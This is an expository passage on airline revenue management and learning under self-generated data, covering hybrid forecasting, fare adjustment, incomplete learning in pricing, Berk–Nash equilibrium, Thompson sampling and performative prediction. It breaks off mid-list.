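Hybrid forecasting changes the forecast itself. It separates customers who want a particular kind of ticket (product-oriented) from those who buy whatever is cheapest (price-oriented). For the product-oriented group, past sales at each fare are a reasonable guide to demand. For the price-oriented group, the airline uses a method called Q-forecasting, after the letter code for the cheapest fare:

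1. It divides the price-oriented bookings at each fare by the share of such customers who would pay that fare. This gives the number who would have bought at the lowest fare.
2. It adds these numbers up and forecasts the total for the next flight.
3. It multiplies the forecast total by the same shares to find how many customers would pay each fare.

*Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments* (Dar, 2006) gives the example of a flight with a total demand of 130. If 8.5% of customers would pay the highest fare, the forecast for that fare is 11, even if nobody bought it on recent flights.

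Dividing by a share resembles inverse-propensity weighting, but a propensity describes the system's own behaviour, so the operator can record it. The share in Q-forecasting describes how customers behave, and the airline has to estimate it.

In the 90-customer case the share is 100%, because every customer would pay the high fare. After the first flight the airline adds its 40 low-fare and 50 high-fare sales and correctly forecasts high-fare demand of 90. It reserves 90 seats for the high fare and sells the other ten at the low fare. On the next flight it records 10 low-fare and 80 high-fare sales, which again add up to 90. The spiral stops, and each flight after the first earns 87.

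The airline also has to decide which group each customer belongs to. In Dar's simulations, a customer who bought a ticket while a cheaper one was on sale for the same itinerary counted as product-oriented, and a customer who bought the cheapest ticket on sale counted as price-oriented. This rule probably puts some people in the wrong group. For example, a business traveller who would have paid for a flexible ticket anyway counts as price-oriented if the cheaper tickets were no longer on sale.

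### Fare adjustment

The airline still loses 3 per flight because Littlewood's rule counts each low-fare sale as a gain of 0.7, although the buyer would otherwise have paid 1. Fare adjustment corrects this by replacing each fare with the revenue the airline gains by offering it.

Suppose all customers buy the cheapest ticket available. Let $f_k$ be the $k$-th highest fare, $Q_k$ the number of customers willing to pay at least $f_k$, and $d_k = Q_k - Q_{k-1}$ the number who join when the airline opens that fare. If $f_k$ is the lowest fare on sale, revenue is $f_k Q_k$. Opening it brings in $d_k f_k$ from new customers, but the $Q_{k-1}$ existing customers now pay $f_{k-1} - f_k$ less each. The adjusted fare is the net gain per new customer:

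$$f'_k = \frac{f_k Q_k - f_{k-1} Q_{k-1}}{Q_k - Q_{k-1}} = f_k - \frac{Q_{k-1}(f_{k-1} - f_k)}{d_k}.$$

Economists call this marginal revenue. Fiig and colleagues work it out for a flight with 100 seats and six fares, assuming no randomness in demand:

| Lowest fare on sale | New customers | All customers | Revenue | Adjusted fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 |
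| $1,000 | 10.9 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 |
| $800 | 14.8 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 |
| $600 | 19.9 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 |
| $400 | 26.9 | 103.7 | $41,486 | −$172 |
| $200 | 36.3 | 140.0 | $28,000 | −$372 |

The revenue column ignores the limit of 100 seats. If the airline opens the $400 fare, 26.9 new customers pay about $10,800, but the 76.8 who would have paid $600 save $200 each, which costs the airline about $15,400. The loss is roughly $4,600, or $172 per new customer. The two lowest fares should therefore stay closed however many seats are empty. At the best price of $600, the plane leaves with 23 empty seats, but filling it at $400 would bring in only $40,000.

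In this example, every fare except the highest drops by the same $572 because the fares are evenly spaced and each $200 increase loses the same proportion of the remaining customers, about 26%.

When demand is random, the airline can put the adjusted fares into the multi-fare version of Littlewood's rule. With the same average demands, the original fares would allow up to 46 sales at $600 or less, including up to 20 at $400 or less. The adjusted fares allow up to 16 sales at $600 or less and none at $400 or less.

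Most flights carry both kinds of customer, so the adjusted fare is a weighted average. If half of the new customers at $400 were product-oriented, the adjusted fare would be the average of $400 and −$172, or $114. The $400 fare could then stay on sale as long as the flight had room.

The method also covers more complicated patterns of choice. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2004) showed that an airline needs to consider only the combinations of open fares that earn the most for a given number of seats sold. Fiig and colleagues proved that moving from one of these combinations to the next is equivalent to adding a separate group of customers who pay the adjusted fare. An airline can therefore keep its old software, which assumes separate groups, and change only the numbers it enters. This works exactly if each combination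 contains all the fares in the one before it, and approximately otherwise.

### Results from a simulated airline market

Most of the evidence on hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment comes from the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator (PODS), which Craig Hopperstad developed at Boeing. PODS draws a maximum price at random for each simulated passenger, with a higher average for business travellers. The passenger picks the ticket on sale below that price with the lowest total cost, meaning the fare plus a dollar value for the inconvenience of its conditions. The airlines' forecasting programs receive only past simulated bookings, so the retraining loop runs much as it would at a real airline, and a spiral can develop.

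Fiig and colleagues simulated an airline with 126 flight legs and six fares without conditions, first as a monopoly and then against a similar competitor. Both airlines began with standard forecasts and network control, which weighs a connecting passenger's fare against the fares of the local passengers it would displace. Only the first airline adopted the repairs. Dar tested hybrid forecasting, without fare adjustment, in one market with two airlines and another with four. In both markets, the airline with hybrid forecasting used either network control or simpler single-flight control. The gains in the table are relative to the same control method with standard forecasts.

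| Study and market | Control method | Repair | Revenue gain | Share of seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiig and colleagues, monopoly | Network | Hybrid | 15.8% | 85.4% → 85.1% |
| Same | Network | Hybrid and fare adjustment | 34.5% | 85.4% → 74.1% |
| Fiig and colleagues, two airlines | Network | Hybrid | 10.0% | 85.5% → 84.8% |
| Same | Network | Hybrid and fare adjustment | 20.3% | 85.5% → 68.5% |
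| Dar, two airlines | Single-flight | Hybrid | 2.6% | 83.6% → 84.3% |
| Same | Network | Hybrid | 3.3% | 82.8% → 88.1% |
| Dar, four airlines | Single-flight | Hybrid | 1.7% | 83.2% → 81.8% |
| Same | Network | Hybrid | 1.9% | 84.9% → 86.8% |

For the monopoly, hybrid forecasting raised revenue from an index of 100 to 115.8, and adding fare adjustment raised it to 134.5. Under competition, the corresponding figures were 110.0 and 120.3. In both markets, revenue per occupied seat rose by half or more. Fare adjustment also left more seats empty, as the six-fare example would suggest, so a manager who judged the system by how full the planes were would have thought it was failing.

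Competition reduced the gain because a passenger who couldn't get a cheap seat from one airline could often buy one from the other. The competitor kept its standard methods, yet its revenue rose by 14% as it took passengers the first airline had turned away and filled 93% of its seats. Fiig and colleagues did not simulate a market in which both airlines adopted the repairs.

### Why the gains differ so much

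Dar's gains are much smaller than those of Fiig and colleagues, and the control method explains only part of the difference. When both studies used two airlines and network control, hybrid forecasting added 10.0% for Fiig and colleagues and 3.3% for Dar.

Ticket conditions are probably a large part of the explanation. In Dar's two-airline market, the cheapest fare went off sale 21 days before departure and all but the highest fare had some deadline, so many business travellers who booked late couldn't switch to a cheaper fare even if the forecasts were poor. Fiig and colleagues set no such deadlines. Even when they added cancellation fees and made the cheaper tickets non-refundable, the airline facing a competitor gained about 13% from hybrid forecasting. In Dar's four-airline market, about half of the routes also kept a more restricted set of fares, which left even less revenue for a repair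 to recover.

In the two-airline market, Dar supplied the shares of customers willing to pay each fare, while in the four-airline market the airline had to estimate them from its bookings. The gain was smaller with four airlines, but so much else changed between the markets that the results don't show how much of the gap came from estimation error.

Some of the standard forecasts in Dar's simulations were too high. Single-flight control, which forecasts demand for each fare on each flight, underestimated high-fare demand, as in a spiral. Network control needs a forecast for each fare on each complete itinerary. Dar found that these forecasts were too high because many itineraries had very few bookings, and those varied a lot. The airline then turned away too many low-fare passengers. When it moved from single-flight to network control in the two-airline market without changing its forecasting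 method, its revenue rose by 0.74% and its competitor's by 1.15%. Hybrid forecasting lowered the network forecasts, which is why the planes became fuller in Dar's network-control tests.

In the 2008 MIT lecture *Airline Revenue Management*, Belobaba reports that an airline using network control, hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment together gained 3.86% over standard single-flight control, and 3.43% without fare adjustment. This market also mixed restricted and unrestricted fares. For an airline that still has ticket conditions on many routes, gains of 2–4% seem a better guide than the 20–35% that Fiig and colleagues found.

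### Evidence from real airlines

The people who tested these methods were often their inventors. Hopperstad and Belobaba devised Q-forecasting, Fiig and Karl Isler developed fare adjustment at two airlines, and all four wrote the paper that reported the largest gains, using Hopperstad's simulator, PODS. The results may still be right, but PODS passengers follow a fairly simple rule, and the repairs are based on a similar model of how people choose.

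Weatherford and Pölt used real bookings, but an airline's records don't show what its customers would have done under different seat controls, so any revenue gain calculated from such records depends on a model of demand. A live comparison can also be biased. If an airline closes cheap fares on half of its flights, some customers will move to the other half and make those flights look better than they should.

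PROS, which sells revenue management systems, describes almost two years of work with Etihad Airways, including about seven months of testing on real data, and reports better estimates of unconstrained demand. This is weak evidence that such systems raise revenue, since the seller chooses which customers and results to publicise. Better forecasts also may not raise revenue. Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019) note in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* that people have often questioned the link and that earlier research had not settled it.

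Belobaba said in 2008 that many airlines had not adopted the repairs and that some had gone back to hand-written rules because they no longer trusted their systems. The large US airline whose analysts inflated its forecasts seems to have been in a similar position.

### Learning what customers would pay

Hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment both need an estimate of how many customers would pay each fare, and the estimate has to change as departure approaches. The bookings that could supply it are self-censored because, as Belobaba points out, an airline learns how many price-oriented customers will pay a given fare only when it has closed all cheaper fares. An airline whose protection level has fallen to zero therefore stops learning how many would pay the higher fare.

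Even an airline that regularly closes its low fares may have few useful observations for any one route. Pooling all routes gives more data but hides differences between them. Boyer (2010), in *Statistical Methods for Forecasting and Estimating Passenger Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, tested a compromise in PODS by grouping routes on which customers seemed similarly willing to pay more, and found that this raised revenue. The timing of closures is also a problem because airlines tend to close low fares on busy flights and shortly before departure, when more business travellers are booking. An airline that applied those observations to earlier bookings would probably overestimate what people will pay.

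Errors of this kind can be expensive. In the six-fare example, each $200 fare increase drives away about 26% of the remaining customers. If the airline believes it loses only 14%, the amount it subtracts from each fare below $1,200 rises from $572 to about $1,236. All of those adjusted fares are then negative, so the airline sells only at $1,200 and earns $37,486 a flight instead of $46,100, a loss of 19%.

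Retraining the demand forecast doesn't correct the mistake. The airline believes that 47% of customers would pay $1,200, so when it sells 31 tickets, it attributes the low sales to a market of only about 66 people, when the true number is 140. The adjusted fares in this example don't depend on the size of the market, so the airline keeps every lower fare closed, and its bookings continue to fit its beliefs.

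## Incomplete learning when the model is correct

The airline that spiralled down had a model that could not describe flexible customers. But a seller with a correct model also often fails to find the true parameters, even if it re-estimates all of them after every sale. This failure is called incomplete learning, and it happens because the learner's own actions stop producing informative data.

### One price cannot reveal a slope

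Suppose a shop sells $100 - 10p$ units a week on average at price $p$. The best price is 5, which brings in 250 a week. The owner knows that demand is a straight line, but not which one. Each week she refits the line to all past sales and charges the price with the highest estimated revenue, which is $a/(2b)$ for an estimated line $a - bp$.

If her estimate is $120 - 15p$, she charges 4 and expects to sell 60 units. She does sell 60 on average, because the true line gives the same value at that price. Every line through this point fits her sales equally well, so more weeks of charging 4 make her surer of the 60 but give her no information about the slope. She earns 240 a week, slightly less than she could. But she could equally have settled on $40 - 2.5p$. She would then charge 8, sell 20 as predicted and earn only 160.

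Refitting tends to bring a seller to such a point. The prices settle as the estimates do, and the seller can learn the slope only from differences between prices.

Economists have known of the problem for half a century. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared a shop choosing between prices to a gambler choosing between slot machines, and found that even one that experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true. Suppose they are $100 - 10p$ and $70 - 5p$, and the seller gives the first a probability of one third. Her expected revenue is then highest at a price of 6, where both models predict sales of 40. Sales at that price can't help her tell which model is true, so after a thousand weeks her probability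 is still one third. Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller who charges the price that looks best, but avoids such uninformative prices, can keep her total loss below a fixed amount however long she sells, under one further assumption.

Two candidate demand models are easy to tell apart because a single informative price is enough. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) allowed demand to be any linear function of price and asked how much a seller needs to vary prices. They found that the seller must accumulate information about the slope at an adequate rate without straying too far from the prices that look best.

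### Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium

The owner who charges 4 is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. Her action is the best one given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about the results of that action, though they may be wrong about every other action.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to people whose model may be misspecified. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the action is again the best one given the beliefs, but the beliefs only have to fit the resulting data as well as the model allows. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of the time the person takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ the true distribution of outcomes and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the distribution that the model gives with parameters $\theta$. The beliefs may include only values of $\theta$ that minimise

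$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where the expectation is over true outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often the person takes each action. Actions she never takes have no weight, so the data place no limits on what she believes about them.

If the model is correct, some $\theta$ brings this sum to zero, so the best fit is a perfect fit for the actions taken, and every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the model is misspecified, the predictions can stay wrong even for actions the person takes all the time. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and sells, on average, 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The true demand line is $42 - 4p$, but the monopolist rules out any intercept above 40 and any slope steeper than 3.5. In the only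 equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes the line is $40 - \tfrac{10}{3}p$. He therefore expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, and both predictions stay wrong indefinitely. He expects to earn 66.7 at either price, but the low price earns 68 on average and the high price 20.

A careful check of the monopolist's records would reveal a problem. The same check would find nothing wrong in the shop that charges 4.

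### An advertiser who stops learning

A wrong belief can confirm itself, but a learner won't necessarily end up holding one. A seller who is unsure about demand and adjusts her price a little after each sale produces some variation, and two different prices are in principle enough to identify a linear demand curve. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that, for a large class of decision rules, the total variation is too small to identify the curve.

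Their main example is a firm that chooses an advertising level $x$ and then sees sales of $y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Advertising costs $x^2/2$. A firm that believes the intercept is $a$ and the slope is $b$ expects a profit of $a + bx - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = b$.

Let the true values be $\alpha = \beta = 10$. The best action is then 10, which produces average sales of 110 and a profit of 60. Suppose the firm believes that the intercept is 35 and the slope is 5. It chooses 5 and predicts sales of $35 + 5 \times 5 = 60$. True average sales are $10 + 10 \times 5 = 60$, so the firm sees nothing that contradicts its belief. Its profit is only 47.5, but it has no reason to try 10 because it expects a profit of only 35 from that.

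Every belief on the curve $a = 10 + 10b - b^2$ confirms itself in this way:

| Believed slope and action | Believed intercept | Sales, predicted and actual | Profit | Profit it expects from action 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 60 | 47.5 | 35 |
| 8 | 26 | 90 | 58 | 56 |
| 10 (true) | 10 | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | −14 | 130 | 58 | 56 |

A firm that underestimates the return to advertising attributes too many of its sales to baseline demand, and one that overestimates it attributes too few.

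### How variation turns into knowledge of the slope

The firm starts with a normal distribution over possible intercepts and slopes and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let $\bar{x}_t$ be its average action after $t$ campaigns and $A_t$ the number of observations, where both count the initial belief as if it were earlier data. Let $D_t = x_{t+1} - \bar{x}_t$ be the distance between the next action and that average. Slope precision $V_t$ is one divided by the variance of the firm's belief about the slope. It and the slope estimate $b_t$ change as follows:

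$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \frac{A_t}{A_t + 1}\, D_t^2$$

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \frac{A_t}{A_t + 1} \cdot \frac{D_t}{V_{t+1}}\, \left(y_{t+1} - a_t - b_t x_{t+1}\right)$$

Suppose the firm has nine observations with an average action of 5. If it chooses 5 again, it adds nothing to slope precision and attributes any surprise in sales entirely to the intercept. If it chooses 7, it adds $0.9 \times 2^2 = 3.6$ to slope precision. $V_t$ is the sum of squared distances between past actions and their average, plus what the firm knew at the start. If $V_t$ grows without limit, the firm learns the truth. If it levels off, the firm ends up with a wrong slope but correct predictions for the action it settles on.

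For the advertiser, $V_t$ levels off. The firm's next action equals its slope estimate, and the estimate moves in proportion to $D_t$, so once $A_t$ is large the distance changes roughly by

$$D_{t+1} \approx \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\right) D_t .$$

If $V_t$ is 10, a typical shock raises or lowers the distance by 10%. A rise followed by a fall leaves $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ of it, so over many campaigns the distance tends to shrink. Smaller distances bring less information, which leads to smaller revisions and still smaller distances. Although the shrinkage gets weaker as $V_t$ rises, Kaji and colleagues prove that $V_t$ doesn't keep growing forever, even slowly. Policy-gradient training, a trial-and-error method used on language models, can also commit too early.

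The general result requires the decision rule to be smooth when the firm is nearly certain, and to satisfy a transversality condition. The firm then ends up with a wrong slope estimate with probability one, for almost every true parameter. Transversality means that the firm's action changes if it raises its slope estimate and lowers its intercept estimate by just enough to leave its sales prediction for the current action unchanged. Data from the current action can't show whether such a revision is right. The advertiser meets the condition because its spending depends on the slope alone.

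Responding to beliefs can prevent learning because the response makes $D_t$ shrink. A rule that aims for a fixed level of predicted sales violates the condition, because the revision just described doesn't change the action it chooses. Kaji and colleagues give an example in which such a rule, starting from beliefs concentrated around the truth, learns completely with probability close to one. Its corrections also get smaller, but slowly enough that the sum of their squares grows without limit.

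Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers that shared the same correct model and the same initial belief, centred on the true values of 10 and 10. After 5,000 campaigns, their beliefs lay very close to the curve of self-confirming beliefs, and their slope estimates had almost stopped changing. Purely because of luck in their early sales, 56% ended up overestimating the intercept and 44% underestimating it.

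The theorem guarantees an error but sets no minimum size for it. The advertiser loses $(b - 10)^2/2$ per campaign, so a final slope of 9 costs 0.5 out of a possible 60, while a slope of 5 costs 12.5. The proof also assumes that the market is stable and that the firm learns only from its own results, not from competitors' prices or outside studies.

### Learners who plan ahead

The advertiser so far cares only about the current campaign. A firm that planned ahead would sometimes deviate from the choice that looks best now in order to gain information. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study a firm that maximises its total profit over time but values a unit of profit in the next period at only $\delta$ times a unit now. For every discount factor $\delta$ below one, the optimal policy also ends with a wrong slope, with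 probability one for almost every true parameter in the advertising and pricing examples. A policy that learns the true slope in these settings is therefore not optimal, and a firm that understood the theorem would know this from the start.

They also prove that a firm which starts nearly certain of a wrong self-confirming belief will probably stay close to it, even if it experiments optimally. In simulations with a true slope of 1, firms that initially believed the slope was near 0.5 or 1.5 had median beliefs of 0.53 and 1.36 after 1,000 periods. These firms were very impatient. Their discount factor was 0.6, so they valued profit ten periods away at 0.6% of profit now. The theorem also covers patient firms, but the simulations don't show how large patient firms' errors would be.

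### Regret and the √T rate

Researchers usually judge learning algorithms by regret, the total expected loss over $T$ periods compared with someone who knew the true parameters. A seller stuck at a wrong price has regret proportional to $T$. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, its average loss per period shrinks.

For many pricing problems, the best achievable rate is about $\sqrt{T}$. The advertiser shows roughly why. Moving a distance $D$ away from the best-looking action costs $D^2/2$ and adds about $D^2$ to slope precision, so reaching a precision of $V$ costs about $V/2$. After that, the slope estimate has an expected squared error of $1/V$, which costs $1/(2V)$ in each campaign. The total is

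$$\frac{V}{2} + \frac{T}{2V},$$

which is lowest at $V = \sqrt{T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 campaigns, the firm should aim for a precision of 100 and will lose about 100 in total. If it stops at a precision of 10 or goes on to 1,000, it loses about 505. If it stays stuck at a slope of 5, it loses 125,000.

Keskin and Zeevi proved that no policy can beat the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when the seller knows neither the intercept nor the slope at the start. If the seller already knows average demand at one price, the achievable loss grows only like $\log T$, because the seller can then estimate the slope from sales at any other price.

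Sellers can reach about the same rate without knowing the shape of the demand curve. In *Close the Gaps*, Wang, Deng and Ye (2018) consider a retailer with a fixed stock and one selling season who knows only that demand falls smoothly with price and meets some regularity conditions. Their algorithm tests prices within an interval, narrows the interval around the best ones and tests again. In a market of size $n$, where both stock and demand grow with $n$, the algorithm loses about $n^{-1/2}$ of revenue, apart from logarithmic factors. Since revenue grows with $n$, the total loss is about $\sqrt{n}$. Wang and colleagues also show that no other policy can do much better. The best earlier guarantee for this setting was a loss of $n^{-1/4}$, from a method that finished all its testing before using the results to set prices. Ignoring constants, for $n = 10{,}000$ the newer algorithm loses 1% of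 revenue and the earlier method loses 10%.

### Why optimal policies still stop learning

The finding that optimal policies don't learn the truth is consistent with results on algorithms with $\sqrt{T}$ regret, because the two standards give different weight to the future.

In the advertising example, one more unit of slope precision costs about 1/2 now. It reduces the loss in every later campaign by about $1/(2V^2)$. With a discount factor of $\delta$, all those future savings together are worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times as much today, so the extra precision pays only while

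$$V < \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}} .$$

At $\delta = 0.99$, the firm should stop paying for information once its precision reaches about 10, when its slope estimate is typically off by 0.3. At $\delta = 0.9999$, it should continue to a precision of 100. This rough calculation shows that any firm with $\delta$ below one eventually has better uses for its money than a more accurate slope estimate. Losses in the distant future have the same weight in regret as losses today, so if regret is the criterion, further experiments are always worth their cost over an endless series of campaigns.

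Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy's regret grows more slowly than $T$ if and only if the policy earns the best possible average profit for an infinitely patient decision-maker. Such a policy can spend $\sqrt{T}$ on experiments because the average spent per period approaches zero as $T$ grows. A firm that discounts the future pays for the early experiments in full but values their later benefits less.

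Incomplete learning can therefore be quite harmless. The firm that stops at a precision of 10 loses about 0.05 per campaign. Incomplete learning is costly when a firm never considers the value of information or starts out much too confident.

### Remedies

Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proposed a small change to the rule of charging the price that looks best. The seller may not charge a price inside a "taboo interval" around the average of her past prices. The interval shrinks over time, but it keeps $D_t$ in the equations above from vanishing too quickly. Regret grows no faster than $T^{1/2+\epsilon}$, where the seller can make $\epsilon$ as small as she likes. For the advertiser, an interval that reaches $1/\sqrt{2\sqrt{t}}$ to either side of the average would be enough to make slope precision grow like $\sqrt{t}$.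 After 10,000 campaigns, it would reach only 0.07 to either side.

A seller can also schedule test prices and charge the price that currently looks best the rest of the time. The tests have to become rarer over time. If the advertiser moves one unit away from its preferred action in about $\sqrt{t}$ of its first $t$ campaigns, its precision grows at the right rate and its total loss grows like $\sqrt{T}$. If it tests in a fixed share of campaigns, as epsilon-greedy does, it learns faster but its total loss grows in proportion to $T$.

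Thompson sampling needs no schedule or tuning. In each period, the learner draws parameters at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the draw were true, so it experiments less as it becomes more certain. An advertiser with slope precision $V$ draws slopes with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{V}$ around its estimate, so each campaign adds roughly $1/V$ to its precision. Precision then grows roughly like $\sqrt{2t}$, which is again fast enough for a $\sqrt{T}$ loss.

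In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated online florist that pays for search advertising. A florist that bids nothing gets no data on how paid clicks respond to bids. In one test, bidding was profitable, but the florist began by giving that only a 2% probability. When it acted on its best estimate, it never bid, and every season it gave up more than half of the revenue a fully informed florist would have earned. When it acted on random draws from its beliefs instead, it first bid after an average of 50 seasons if it drew once a season, and after three seasons if it drew in every period. Drawing in every period did worse in a strong market, where the best-estimate florist kept producing informative data anyway. Over 500 seasons there, the florist that drew in every period lost $25, compared with $11 for the best-estimate florist.

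The guarantees for Thompson sampling also assume a correct model. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analysed a learner that chooses between two wrong models that recommend different prices. If one model fits better at both prices, the learner settles on it. If each model fits better at the price it recommends, the learner settles on one of them by chance, possibly the one with the worse price. If each model fits worse at the price it recommends, the learner switches between them forever. Regret then grows in proportion to $T$, as it does when the learner settles on the worse price.

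Another approach is to put a value on information directly. Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin (2022), in *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management*, adapted an objective of this kind to an airline that has many flights on sale at once. For a single product, it chooses the fare $f$ that maximises

$$U(f) = R(f) - \eta\, \frac{\sigma(f)}{\phi},$$

where $R(f)$ is expected revenue, $\phi$ is the estimated price sensitivity of customers, $\sigma(f)$ is the uncertainty that would remain about it after offering $f$, and $\eta$ sets the weight on learning. With many flights, every booking feeds the same estimate, so the airline chooses how often to offer each fare across all of them.

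The simulated route had ten fares from $50 to $230 and an average of about four potential customers per flight. On a scale where random fares score 0 and an airline that knows the true price sensitivity scores 100%, a system using the new objective scored 78% and a standard system 71%. The standard system's estimates of price sensitivity were worst where the best fare was low. In one market where the best fare was $70, it offered $50 about 40% of the time. Everyone who arrives buys at $50, so those sales provide no information about price sensitivity. But the mistake cost little revenue, because $50 earned nearly as much as $70. The new objective helped most in markets where the best fare was moderate. In one where it was $110, the standard system charged $90 or less 38% of the time. When the best fare was high, it was also informative, and the two systems did about equally well.

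The objective lacks the kind of regret guarantee that controlled variance pricing has, and the test conditions were favorable. The planes had unlimited seats, price sensitivity was the only unknown, and Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues chose $\eta$ by trying many values in the same simulated markets. They note that a real demand model can have up to 30 parameters and that an airline couldn't search for $\eta$ this way.

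### Why stock is easier to learn from than price

A shop's sales reveal demand only up to the stock it held, but learning how much to stock is easier than learning what to charge. If a greengrocer has 12 kilos of cherries and sells 9, he knows what he would have sold with 8, 10 or 11. A larger stock always reveals at least as much about demand as a smaller one, whereas no price reveals everything that other prices would.

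The greengrocer therefore knows to experiment with larger orders. In the earlier example, demand was 8 kilos on half of all days and 12 on the other half, and a shop that started with 10 kilos kept ordering 10. If it orders one extra kilo a day for five days, it risks at most five more unsold kilos than usual. There is a 1 in 32 chance that demand is 8 on all five days and the shop learns nothing. Otherwise it sells the extra kilo at least once and has a reason to try 12.

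Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, worked out the best possible regret when demand comes in whole units. If the shop records whether it turned anyone away, its regret can stay below a fixed amount forever. If it records only sales, its regret must grow, but only like $\log T$. Both are far better than $\sqrt{T}$.

### Variation that comes for free

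Sometimes a seller's best price keeps changing for reasons unrelated to learning, so the seller can estimate the slope of demand without giving up profit to experiment. With straight-line demand, the best price rises by half of any increase in unit cost, so a shop whose unit cost alternates between 1 and 3 raises and lowers its price by 1. The precision of its slope estimate then grows in proportion to time, and its total loss grows only like $\log T$.

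A limited stock can have the same effect. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, den Boer and Zwart (2015) considered a seller who starts each season with a fixed stock, and any unsold stock is worthless at the end. The best price depends on how much stock and time are left, so it changes during the season even if the seller's beliefs don't. A seller who slightly modifies the rule of always charging the best-looking price then learns the true parameters, with regret that grows no faster than $(\log T)^2$.

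An airline also has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure, so its prices vary without deliberate experiments. This variation is useful only if the model accounts for what caused it, such as the airline closing low fares on busy flights.

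## Performative prediction and the difference between stable and optimal models

Even complete data can mislead a system whose predictions change what people do. If a navigation app shows that a side road is clear, for example, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a widely followed forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

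### Two standards for a good model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a case $z$. Standard theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of cases that appears once the operator deploys the model $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those cases:

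$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model $\theta_{PS}$ is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, much like the beliefs in a Berk–Nash equilibrium:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

An operator who refits a stable model on the data it produced gets the same model back. But refitting compares the model with others only on that data, and the others would have produced different data if deployed.

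Perdomo and colleagues use the term "repeated risk minimisation" for ordinary retraining. In round $t$ the operator deploys $\theta_t$ and collects data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, is the one with the lowest average loss on those data.

The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution and that the operator sees complete cases from it. A lender doesn't see complete cases, because it learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts.

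### A worked example

Suppose a bus company decides how often to run a service. Let $\theta$ be the frequency and $z$ the demand per bus, both in convenient units. Fares bring in $\theta z$ and costs are $\theta^2/2$, so the company's loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Extra buses mostly share the same passengers, so mean demand per bus is $1 - 0.5\theta$.

The company doesn't know this. It measures demand per bus, treats it as fixed and chooses the best frequency for it. Since $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$ is lowest at $\theta = z$, the new frequency equals the demand it has just measured. If the company starts with a trial so small that $\theta$ is practically 0, repeated retraining gives frequencies of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which approach 2/3. At that frequency mean demand is also 2/3, so the model is stable.

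The performative risk is $\theta^2/2 - \theta(1 - 0.5\theta) = \theta^2 - \theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1/2$. The optimal model has a risk of −0.25, and the stable one −0.222. The company therefore runs a third more buses than it should and earns 11% less. From data collected at the stable frequency, it calculates that cutting the frequency to 1/2 would give a risk of −0.208, worse than its current −0.222, because it doesn't expect the remaining buses to fill up.

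### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in $\theta$, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as $\gamma\theta^2/2$. It then has a single clear minimum.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that when a data point moves by one unit, the slope of its loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$. (Their version also limits how fast the slope changes with $\theta$.)
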